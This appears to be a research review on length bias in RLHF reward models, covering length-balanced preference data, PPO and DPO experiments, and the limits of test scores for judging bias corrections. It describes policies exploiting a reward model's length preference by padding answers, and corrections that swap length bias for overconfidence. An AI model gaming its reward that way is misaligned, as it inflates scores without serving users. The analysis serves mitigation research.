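They begin with a toy dataset for classifying phrases as positive or negative. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the answer. But each two-word phrase does, so a model could memorise the phrases without understanding them. It might then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". To prevent this, one would have to balance pairs of words too, then longer combinations.

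Even in balanced data, length can predict the label when combined with prompt type. If longer responses win for explanations and shorter ones win equally often for factual questions, neither length nor prompt type predicts the label alone, but together they predict it well.

Schwartz and Stanovsky's second toy example shows the opposite danger, too much balancing. A model has to learn whether two binary inputs differ. Each input is balanced on its own, so only the combination of the two predicts the label. Balancing the combinations as well makes each one appear equally often with both labels, which leaves the model nothing to learn. They leave open whether a point exists between too little balancing and too much.

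The first argument applies to length balancing more than the second does. Developers who balance one measured feature are far from balancing every combination of features, and the models trained on balanced Stack and WebGPT data still judged responses better than chance. The second argument would matter if developers kept balancing more features until they included the ones that make an answer good.

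Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that models need defaults for when context is incomplete. For example, someone who asks who the president is, without naming a year, usually means the current one. Choosing the longer answer might likewise be a sensible default when a reward model can't tell two answers apart, but a policy can exploit that default by adding text. People asking about the president don't adapt their question to the classifier in this way. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that developers may want to suppress defaults that reflect social biases, and length in a reward model may deserve a similar exception.

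Balancing removes some misleading correlations and can improve generalisation, but researchers disagree about whether it is enough. According to *When More is Less* (2023), earlier work by Idrissi and colleagues and by Kirichenko and colleagues describes balancing as sufficient. *When More is Less* tests this claim on medical data from pairs of hospitals, where a model can use the hospital as a clue to the disease. Making the disease equally common in both hospitals often improved performance on the patient group where the model did worst, but not always. Balancing helped more consistently when the researchers kept the dataset the same size, so part of the harm came from discarding data.

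Neither position rules out balancing for length. Eisenstein (2022), published at about the same time as Schwartz and Stanovsky's paper, concluded that it takes knowledge of the subject to identify which correlations are misleading. For preference data, that means finding out why the longer responses won before deciding how far to balance for length.

### Length preferences in recent reward models

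Fein and colleagues' measurements show how much the answer can vary even for a single reward model. The first two numeric columns below give the share of mathematics problems on which each model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one, when the correct solution was either concise or verbose. The other columns give correlations between reward and length. Those for RewardBench 2 are Spearman correlations pooled over prompts, and those for AlpacaEval and GSM8K are Pearson correlations within a prompt, over 64 sampled responses.

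| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose | RewardBench 2 | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |

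The older DeBERTa model clearly prefers longer solutions. It performed at chance when the solutions were of similar length but was right 84% of the time when the correct one was much longer. The four recent models, whose developers curated their data against verbosity, are harder to describe. The AllenAI model lost 25 points of accuracy when the correct solution was verbose, which suggests a strong preference for brevity, but on RewardBench 2 it tended to give longer responses higher rewards.

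On GSM8K, all four recent models look nearly length-neutral when they score ordinary sampled solutions, with correlations within 0.03 of zero. But they lost between 7.5 and 25 points on verbose solutions to problems from the same collection. These were nearly three times as long as the concise solutions, and the sampled solutions probably varied less in length. A model can therefore be neutral over the lengths it usually scores but biased outside that range.

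Some of the lost accuracy could come from mistakes a language model introduced when writing the verbose versions, since Fein and colleagues do not describe checking them again. But removing the length direction from the activations raised accuracy on verbose solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% for the AllenAI model and from 71.0% to 81.4% for the larger Skywork Qwen model. Mistakes in the text are unlikely to explain gains that large. The Skywork Llama model gained only about two points. For the AllenAI model, the same correction also raised the correlation on RewardBench 2 from 0.37 to 0.44, so the model became less length-neutral by that measure even though it became more neutral as measured by accuracy on verbose solutions.

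The three Skywork models share a training pipeline but have different base models. Their losses on verbose solutions ranged from 7.5 to 13.9 points, and their correlations on RewardBench 2 ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. Similarly, when Bu and colleagues balanced WebGPT, the remaining correlations were −0.11, 0.12 and −0.04 for three different base models. The same data can evidently produce different length preferences depending on what the base model already represents.

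Curation also didn't remove information about length from the recent models. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell verbose from concise solutions using each reward model's activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, it scored at least 0.996 for all four recent models, compared with 0.837 for the older one. The training data affects only how the models use this information.

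## Does balancing stop policies from learning to lengthen?

Balancing can stop a policy from lengthening its answers, but not reliably. In two published PPO experiments, policies trained with a balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than the SFT models they started from. In a third, the answers still grew, though less than with an ordinary reward model. Judges preferred the policy trained with the balanced reward model to the one trained with the ordinary model in only one of the three experiments.

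### PPO with a balanced reward model

Singhal and colleagues ran the experiment on Stack and RLCD, and Bu and colleagues ran it on WebGPT. The lengths are mean tokens per answer, and the last column compares the balanced policy with the ordinary one.

| Study | Dataset | SFT model | Ordinary reward model | Balanced reward model | Balanced against ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | Stack | 203 | 257 | 148 | wins 57% |
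| Singhal and colleagues | RLCD | 59 | 94 | 82 | wins 44% |
| Bu and colleagues | WebGPT | 198 | 261 | 125 | wins 25%, ties 30%, loses 45% |

Singhal and colleagues had a panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compare answers to 500 held-out prompts. Both of their win rates differ from 50% by more than chance would explain. They give no balanced result for WebGPT because the balanced reward model there was barely better than random guessing. (Lamparth and colleagues put the missing entry down to a failed PPO run, which is not the reason that Singhal and colleagues give.)

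Balancing had its best result on Stack, where the balanced policy's answers were 27% shorter than the SFT model's and the judges still preferred them to the ordinary policy's. However, the researchers capped answers at about 256 tokens. The ordinary policy averaged 257, so nearly all its answers must have hit the cap, and several of the printed samples break off mid-sentence. The judges may have preferred the balanced policy partly because it finished its answers. That is unlikely to be the only reason, because the SFT model must have hit the cap less often than the ordinary policy and still won only 42% against it.

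On RLCD, balancing removed only about a third of the growth in length, which is consistent with the reward model's correlation with length having barely changed. Penalizing length directly during PPO, with the ordinary reward model, reduced the mean length further, to 72 tokens, at the same 44% win rate. On Stack and WebGPT, however, PPO with that penalty did not raise the reward at all.

Bu and colleagues' balanced policy wrote less than half as much as the ordinary one, and GPT-4o preferred the ordinary policy's answers nearly twice as often. The balanced policy did worst on prompts where annotators had originally chosen the longer response, winning 20% of comparisons and losing 56%. On the other prompts it won 30% and lost 34%. These two groups are the "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" prompts, whose circular definitions undermined the accuracy comparison. The circularity matters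 less here because the policies wrote new answers, so the definitions alone don't make the two groups' results differ.

The test was probably small, though. Every percentage reported for the two groups is even, which suggests 50 prompts in each. If so, the 95% interval is about ±16 points for the overall 20-point deficit and about ±31 points for the 32-point difference between the groups. GPT-4o probably did judge the balanced policy worse, but there is only weak evidence that some kinds of prompt account for most of the loss.

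### A small correlation can move length a long way

The balanced reward models for Stack and WebGPT had correlations with length of only −0.09 and −0.11, yet the answers shrank by 27% and 37%. The reason may be that PPO accumulates small advantages. For a reward $R$ and a penalty $\lambda$ on drifting from the SFT model, the policy that PPO aims for is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\lambda}$$

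If reward and length are jointly normal among the SFT model's answers to a prompt, the mean length under this policy differs from the SFT mean by

$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = \frac{\rho\,\sigma_R\,\sigma_{\text{length}}}{\lambda}$$

where $\rho$ is the within-prompt correlation and the two $\sigma$ are standard deviations. Suppose that rewards vary by 0.5 and lengths by 50 tokens. With Singhal and colleagues' $\lambda$ of 0.04, a correlation of −0.1 then shortens the mean answer by about 60 tokens. Real runs stop before they reach this optimum, so the formula is no forecast, but it does show that a correlation of 0.1 in either direction is not small once a policy trains against it.

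The correlation between reward and length also has to be measured on the right responses. Bu and colleagues used existing datasets, where the correlation was −0.07 for the ODIN architecture and −0.02 for their adaptive model. PPO with these two reward models produced answers averaging 206 and 228 tokens, slightly longer than the SFT model's 198. Another reward model with a near-zero correlation led to a policy averaging 125 tokens.

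### Random pairing and truncation

Singhal and colleagues also trained policies with the reward models from their two other data remedies, random pairing and confidence-based truncation. On RLCD, the reward model with the lowest correlation produced the longest answers:

| Reward model trained on | Reward-length correlation (within prompt, Pearson) | Mean policy length | Win rate against ordinary PPO |
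|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 0.67 | 94 | – |
| Balanced pairs | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| Truncated data | 0.57 | 97 | 50% |
| Original plus random pairs | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |

One possible explanation is that random pairing widens the spread of rewards, because it teaches the reward model to make confident distinctions. In the formula, the pull on length depends on this spread multiplied by the correlation. Singhal and colleagues don't report the spread, so this is a guess. Some of the differences could also be noise, since each remedy had only one PPO run.

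On Stack, random pairing left answers at the 256-token cap but won 58% against ordinary PPO, slightly more than balancing did. The reward model apparently became better at judging answers without making the policy's answers shorter. On WebGPT, random pairing was about even with ordinary PPO, at 49%. Truncation won 44% on both datasets, unsurprisingly, since its reward models had lost accuracy. The later augmentation methods of Liu, Xiong and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues shortened policies' answers without lowering their win rates, so the way researchers construct the added pairs seems to matter.

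### Did the judges simply prefer longer answers?

Both balancing studies used only language models as judges, and Lamparth and colleagues collect evidence that such judges favour longer answers in a different way from human annotators. A balanced policy that writes shorter answers would then lose some comparisons because of their length, even though balancing was meant to shorten them.

Singhal and colleagues' experiment with the longest of eight SFT answers gives a rough idea of how strong this effect is. On Stack, choosing the longest answer raised the mean from 203 to 249 tokens and won 57% against ordinary SFT answers. The judges there seem to like length, or something that comes with it, which makes the balanced policy's win at 148 tokens more impressive. On RLCD, choosing the longest answer nearly doubled the length, from 59 to 117 tokens, but won only 52%. A difference of 12 tokens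 can therefore hardly explain why the balanced policy won just 44%. (The longest answers may also ramble, which would hide part of the judges' bias.)

In Bu and colleagues' study, GPT-4o also judged more than length. The SFT and ODIN policies wrote answers of almost the same length, but the SFT policy lost to the ordinary policy by 50% to 16% and ODIN by only 31% to 28%. ODIN's answers were 55 tokens shorter than the ordinary policy's, and the balanced policy's were 136 tokens shorter. Length bias may therefore have hurt the balanced policy's results much more than ODIN's, but the study doesn't show how much.

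A length-controlled win rate would help but not settle the matter. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers changed only the length they asked a model to write, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval still ranged from 23% to 29%. Sampling many answers from each policy and having people compare those of similar length would be more convincing, but few answers would match because the policies' mean lengths are 125 and 261 tokens.

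### How much of the reward comes from length

Judges aside, one can ask where a policy's higher reward comes from. The gains within 20-token bins that Singhal and colleagues measured, which they call weighted reward gain, are the part not due to length. Let $p_b$ and $p'_b$ be the shares of SFT and PPO answers that fall in bin $b$, and let $R_b$ and $R'_b$ be their mean rewards. With equally many answers from both models, the total gain splits exactly into two parts:

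$$\Delta R = \sum_b \frac{p_b + p'_b}{2}\,(R'_b - R_b) \;+\; \sum_b (p'_b - p_b)\,\frac{R_b + R'_b}{2}$$

The first sum is the non-length gain, the average improvement among answers of similar length. The second is the gain from moving answers into length bins with higher average rewards. For example, suppose short SFT answers have an average reward of 0 and long ones have an average reward of 1, and PPO raises both averages by 0.1 while increasing the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. The mean reward rises by 0.7, of which 0.1, or 14%, is non-length gain.

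On WebGPT, the non-length gain was about 0.02 out of a total reward gain of 0.82, or 2%. With the penalty $\lambda$ tripled, the total gain fell to 0.20, while the non-length part was 0.03. The looser penalty therefore gave the policy about 0.6 more reward, practically all of it from longer answers. On Stack, the non-length gain was 0.48 out of 0.89 and fell to 0.37 under the stronger penalty, so the looser penalty allowed some improvement besides length.

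When SFT and PPO answers barely overlap in length, as on WebGPT, some length bins may contain answers from only one model, so they have no difference to average. Non-length gain is also not necessarily an improvement in quality, because rewarding bullet points or a confident tone would raise rewards within bins too.

Nobody has published this breakdown for a balanced reward model, where it would be especially useful. When the balanced Stack policy shortened its answers from 203 to 148 tokens, its reward may have risen because the answers improved at a given length or because the reward model scored shorter answers higher. If the reward model favored shorter answers, the second sum would be positive even though the policy was writing less, which would show that balancing had replaced a preference for long answers with a preference for short ones.

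### ChatGLM's policies

Hou and colleagues trained both PPO and DPO policies using reward models with bucket-based length balancing. They report these mean lengths in tokens:

| Model | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 255.3 | 237.4 | 427.5 |
| ChatGLM-32B | 305.6 | 379.6 | 410.9 |

These runs don't isolate the effect of balancing, because the researchers didn't train any policy with an unbalanced reward model. The larger model's PPO answers grew by 24%, but without balancing they might have grown more or by the same amount. Hou and colleagues write that every trained model gave longer answers than its SFT model, but their figures show that the smaller PPO policy's answers became 7% shorter.

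That smaller policy's overall score on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, rose from 4.58 to 4.90, while the DPO policy reached only 4.80 with answers 80% longer. For the larger model, Hou and colleagues also asked people to compare PPO and SFT answers to 400 instructions. PPO won 30%, lost 15% and tied the rest. Its biggest lead was in creative writing (40% to 8%), where they suspect that longer answers also raised the automatic scores.

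The DPO results show how easily responses can become longer again after balancing. Hou and colleagues used the reward model to pick pairs of responses with clearly different rewards, then trained the policy on those pairs. They do not mention balancing the pairs by length. If the reward model favoured longer responses even slightly, this selection could have strengthened that preference in the policy's training data.

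### How a policy can lengthen despite balanced data

As training changes the policy, its answers may differ from those in the balanced dataset in ways that the reward model was not trained to handle. In the linear example, a reward model with no length correlation on its training data scored longer answers higher as soon as quality and length were more strongly correlated in the responses it scored. Balancing can make this problem worse because it discards many of the pairs with large length gaps.

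Lamparth and colleagues describe a case of this kind in DPO. In experiments by Park and colleagues (2024), the policy's implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on the preference data but substantially on answers sampled from the trained policy, so checking the preference data alone would have shown little sign of the problem. Adding a length penalty to the training objective made the answers shorter, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in implicit reward in 11 of 12 settings.

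The other possibility is that the training algorithm favours longer answers regardless of the data. The evidence on PPO is against this. Singhal and colleagues trained a policy with their harmlessness reward model, whose scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and the answers did not get longer. PPO also shortened answers when the reward model was trained on length-balanced Stack or WebGPT data. In these experiments, PPO seems to have lengthened answers only when the reward favoured longer ones.

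DPO gives more reason for suspicion. Its implicit reward is a sum over the tokens of the response:

$$r_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The implicit reward sums over a response's tokens, so a small change in the average token can add up to a large change in the reward of a long response. Suppose training has made the average token slightly less probable, with a log ratio of −0.02, and $\beta$ is 0.1. A 300-token response then has an implicit reward of −0.6, and a 100-token response has −0.2. If the longer response is the chosen one, the loss on the pair is 0.91 and its gradient has a weight of 0.60. If the shorter one is chosen, the loss is 0.51 and the weight is 0.40. Even with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the gradients of the longer-chosen pairs would have about 1.5 times the weight.

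*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) found that DPO's loss was large on longer-chosen pairs and small on shorter-chosen ones, which is the pattern this example would produce. This imbalance affects training, but it does not prove that the policy will end up writing more. In the example, the extra push toward long responses only makes up for probability they have already lost. On balanced pairs, with length as the only thing to learn, the loss is lowest when the two implicit rewards are equal, which happens when the policy gives the long response the same probability relative to the short one as the reference model does.

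Lu and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that the sum over tokens makes DPO depend on length. Their method, SamPO, randomly selects the same number of token terms from both responses, so that neither contributes more because it is longer. It changes the loss instead of the data, and according to Lamparth and colleagues, its experiments do not separate better answers from shorter ones.

Comparisons of PPO and DPO on ordinary data don't show how much the algorithm contributes to lengthening. In Singhal and colleagues' DPO runs, mean length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. These increases were all smaller than with PPO. But for both ChatGLM models, DPO lengthened answers more than PPO did. None of these DPO runs is known to have used balanced pairs, and Olmo 3, whose answers did become shorter, capped the length gap in part of its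 data. A direct test would train DPO on balanced pairs and on a random subsample of the same size, then compare answer lengths.

### What a fixed test set cannot show

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues ask whether a developer could tell from test scores that a correction for length has worked. They classify the outcomes by whether the policy's answers become better or worse by the true standard of quality, and whether some other unwanted feature, such as overconfidence, also changes.

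| True quality of the policy's answers | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

They prove that a tester cannot reliably use test scores to distinguish success, with or without a side effect, from substitution or overcorrection. This holds for accuracy, correlations and any combination of them, even if the tester knows the true quality of every test response. The proof keeps the test set, reward model and correction fixed and varies only the policy from which training starts. Four starting policies lead to four different outcomes with identical test scores.

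A simplified example shows how the effect of a length correction on confidence depends on the starting policy. Suppose the correction removes a reward for length, and the policy's answers become one standard deviation shorter as a result. Under the same assumptions as the length formula above, the policy's average confidence then changes by $-\rho$ standard deviations, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between length and confidence among the starting policy's answers. If its long and short answers are equally confident, average confidence doesn't change. If its longer answers contain more hedging, with $\rho = -0.3$, average confidence rises by 0.3 standard deviations. Other models or people wrote the responses in the test set, so it contains no information about this policy's $\rho$.

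In Lamparth and colleagues' run with a length penalty, mean length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, while stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and accuracy on the factual questions fell from 56% to 41%.

The theorem shows that test scores can mislead, but not how often they do. Good accuracy on length-matched pairs is still a reason to expect a better policy, but not proof. Lamparth and colleagues cite a practical example from a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues, in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy.

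In their scheme, they also class Bu and colleagues' balanced policy and Singhal and colleagues' RLCD policy as either overcorrection or harmful substitution. There is no way to tell which, because neither group measured anything like confidence. They class the Stack policy as a success, possibly with side effects. These labels depend on the judges' win rates reflecting true quality, which is doubtful when the policies differ so much in length. They also don't account for the possibility that some of the accuracy the RLCD reward model lost through balancing was real, in which case the policy may have done worse simply because its reward model was worse.

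### Checks on the policy itself

A second theorem shows that the outcomes can be told apart by comparing the policies trained before and after the correction, provided that one measures their true quality and every relevant feature. Nobody can observe true quality directly, and a list of features is never complete, so in practice the checks can only rule out changes in what the researchers chose to measure. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods and found none that reported enough to meet even that standard. They recommend that developers who claim to have reduced a bias should:

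- use the corrected reward model in best-of-N sampling or a short reinforcement learning run, and report how the quality of the answers changes
- track features that the correction did not target, including at least confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), alongside length
- report the overall size of the rewards before and after the correction
- repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families

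The size of the rewards matters because halving every reward has the same effect on PPO as doubling $\lambda$. If balancing shrinks the rewards, the policy stays closer to the SFT model, and its answers may lengthen less even if the reward model favours length just as strongly. Bu and colleagues guarded against this by normalising the rewards from all their models. Singhal and colleagues do not mention normalising rewards for their balanced runs. On RLCD, however, smaller rewards probably do not explain the drop in mean length from 94 to 82 tokens, since tripling $\lambda$ with the ordinary reward model gave a mean of 97. On WebGPT, tripling $\lambda$ nearly halved the mean length, so a balanced run there would have been hard to interpret without knowing the size of the rewards.

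Best-of-N sampling is the least compute-intensive of these checks for balanced data. A developer can draw 64 answers per prompt from the SFT model once, score them with the ordinary reward model, the balanced one and one trained on an equally large random subsample, and compare each model's top-scoring answers for length, correctness and confidence. All three score the same answers, and multiplying a model's rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which answer ranks first. But the answers stay within the SFT model's usual range, so detecting a length preference that appears only in much longer answers would still require a PPO run.
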